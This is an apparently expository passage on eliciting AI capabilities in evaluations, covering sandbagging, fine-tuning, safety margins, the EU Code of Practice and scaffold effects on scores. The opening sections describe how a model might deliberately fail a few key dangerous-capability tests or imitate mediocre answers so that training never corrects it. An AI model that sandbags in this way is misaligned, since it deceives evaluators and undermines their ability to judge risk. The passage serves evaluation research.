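Underperformance by the model itself is harder to rule out. A model may refuse a task, imitate how a mediocre human would do it, or fail deliberately. Developers can deal with most refusals by testing a version trained to help with any request. This training will probably remove a general reluctance to do harmful tasks, because the reluctance will show up in many of the training examples. A model that fails deliberately on only a few important tests is less likely to reveal this during training.

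Evaluators can look for evidence that a model isn't deliberately underperforming. They can check whether it can work out how to fail on purpose, whether its score fits the trend from weaker models, and whether it fails easy questions while solving harder ones of the same kind. None of these checks is conclusive. Abilities sometimes improve suddenly, and nobody may know what score to expect on an unusual task.

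The alternative is to fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the test. Hofstätter and colleagues found that this worked best on models with deliberately hidden abilities. It can rule out deliberate failure in an unfamiliar model only if the model also holds back on the training tasks, the scoring penalises it for doing so, and the training then removes the behaviour.

Any of these can go wrong:

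- If evaluators split ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing, a model may hold back on only one, and that one may be in the test half. The training would then never correct it.
- If human graders don't know how well the model could have done, they can't tell a deliberately mediocre answer from its best one. This becomes more likely as models overtake people.
- If the model never tries its best approach during reinforcement learning, there is no success to reward.
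- If there are only a few good demonstrations, the training may be too short to remove the behaviour.

Developers can allow for better elicitation later by adding a safety margin, which means treating a model as somewhat more capable than its score. The margin might have to be large. In METR's 2024 experiment, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%, and OpenAI's post-training raised the score by more than 20 points, so a 20-point margin would have been too small.

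### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes several of these conditions. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those that could pose what EU law calls systemic risk. Developers that sign it commit to elicitation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. The methods must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of the model deliberately failing. The code mentions prompts, scaffolds, tools, computing budgets and fine-tuning as ways to do this.

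Developers must be able to elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it in the scenario being assessed. They must also match the model's expected use, for example by giving it the same tools it will have in a product. Evaluators should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to fix bugs and refusals that could lower the score, and, where appropriate, access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

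The code doesn't set a token budget, a number of attempts or a safety margin, so whether a developer has done enough is a matter of judgement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can also show that they comply with EU law in another way. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the law on 2 August 2026.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking compliance because developers publish different amounts of detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported with the code's requirements. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in hacking tests and five attempts per question in some tests on weapons. Readers can learn something from such details about the effort behind a low score, but not whether a skilled attacker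 would have done better.

### Do scores understate models or flatter them?

Some researchers think models are widely under-elicited, so most published scores are too low. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what users would later get it to do. Companies now put far more effort into building the next model than exploring the current one, and people will probably know much better prompts and scaffolds in three years. A safety rule triggered by a certain score might therefore take effect too late.

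There is good evidence that large gaps can exist. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with extensive elicitation. The results from AISI and *AutoformBench* show that newer models can also gain a lot from larger budgets, tools or a prompt to continue.

Sceptics reply that reinforcement learning has already elicited much of the capability that was easy to elicit, at least in programming and mathematics, where developers train models heavily. METR's work on scaffolds in 2024 improved performance much less than OpenAI's post-training had. Many failures also seem to come from a lack of understanding, which no scaffold would fix. Under-elicitation seems more likely in messy work with no clear score, such as running a small business, because developers have trained models less on it.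 Researchers could test this directly by applying today's best methods to a model from 18 months ago and measuring how much of the gap to current models closes.

Conversely, hand-built scaffolds can make the model itself look too good. A scaffold designed for one test can contain its builders' knowledge of how to do the tasks. For example, the reward model in METR's most complex scaffold learned from 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* finds that developers' reported scores are 2 to 4% higher than the best open scaffolds achieve, and attributes this to prompt design, selection among several answers and extra computation. A customer who uses the model without these aids won't get the same results.

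This is a good reason not to describe such a score as the ability of the model alone, but the score still matters when assessing danger, since an attacker can build a scaffold too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* draws a similar distinction. It recommends comparing models by testing them in several scaffolds and reporting how far the conclusions change. If the aim is to evaluate a finished product, the scaffold belongs in the measurement because it is part of what is being sold.

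| How the evaluator gets the score | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| One response to a plain prompt | What will a casual user get on the first try? |
| The same simple scaffold and budget for every model | Which model does better under these conditions? |
| Several scaffolds for every model | Does the ranking depend on the scaffold? |
| The finished product, with repeated runs | How well and how reliably will it do its job? |
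| The best prompts, tools and budget the evaluator can find, with a separate final test | What could a skilled user or attacker do with the model now? |
| The same effort, with fine-tuning and a safety margin | What might someone do with it after further improvements? |

*Frontier Lag* argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it also describes how the testers elicited those capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6 proofs out of 230 fairly measure what it can do in a single response without Lean, but 163 is the relevant figure for a university deciding whether the model could help it turn a textbook into computer-checked proofs.
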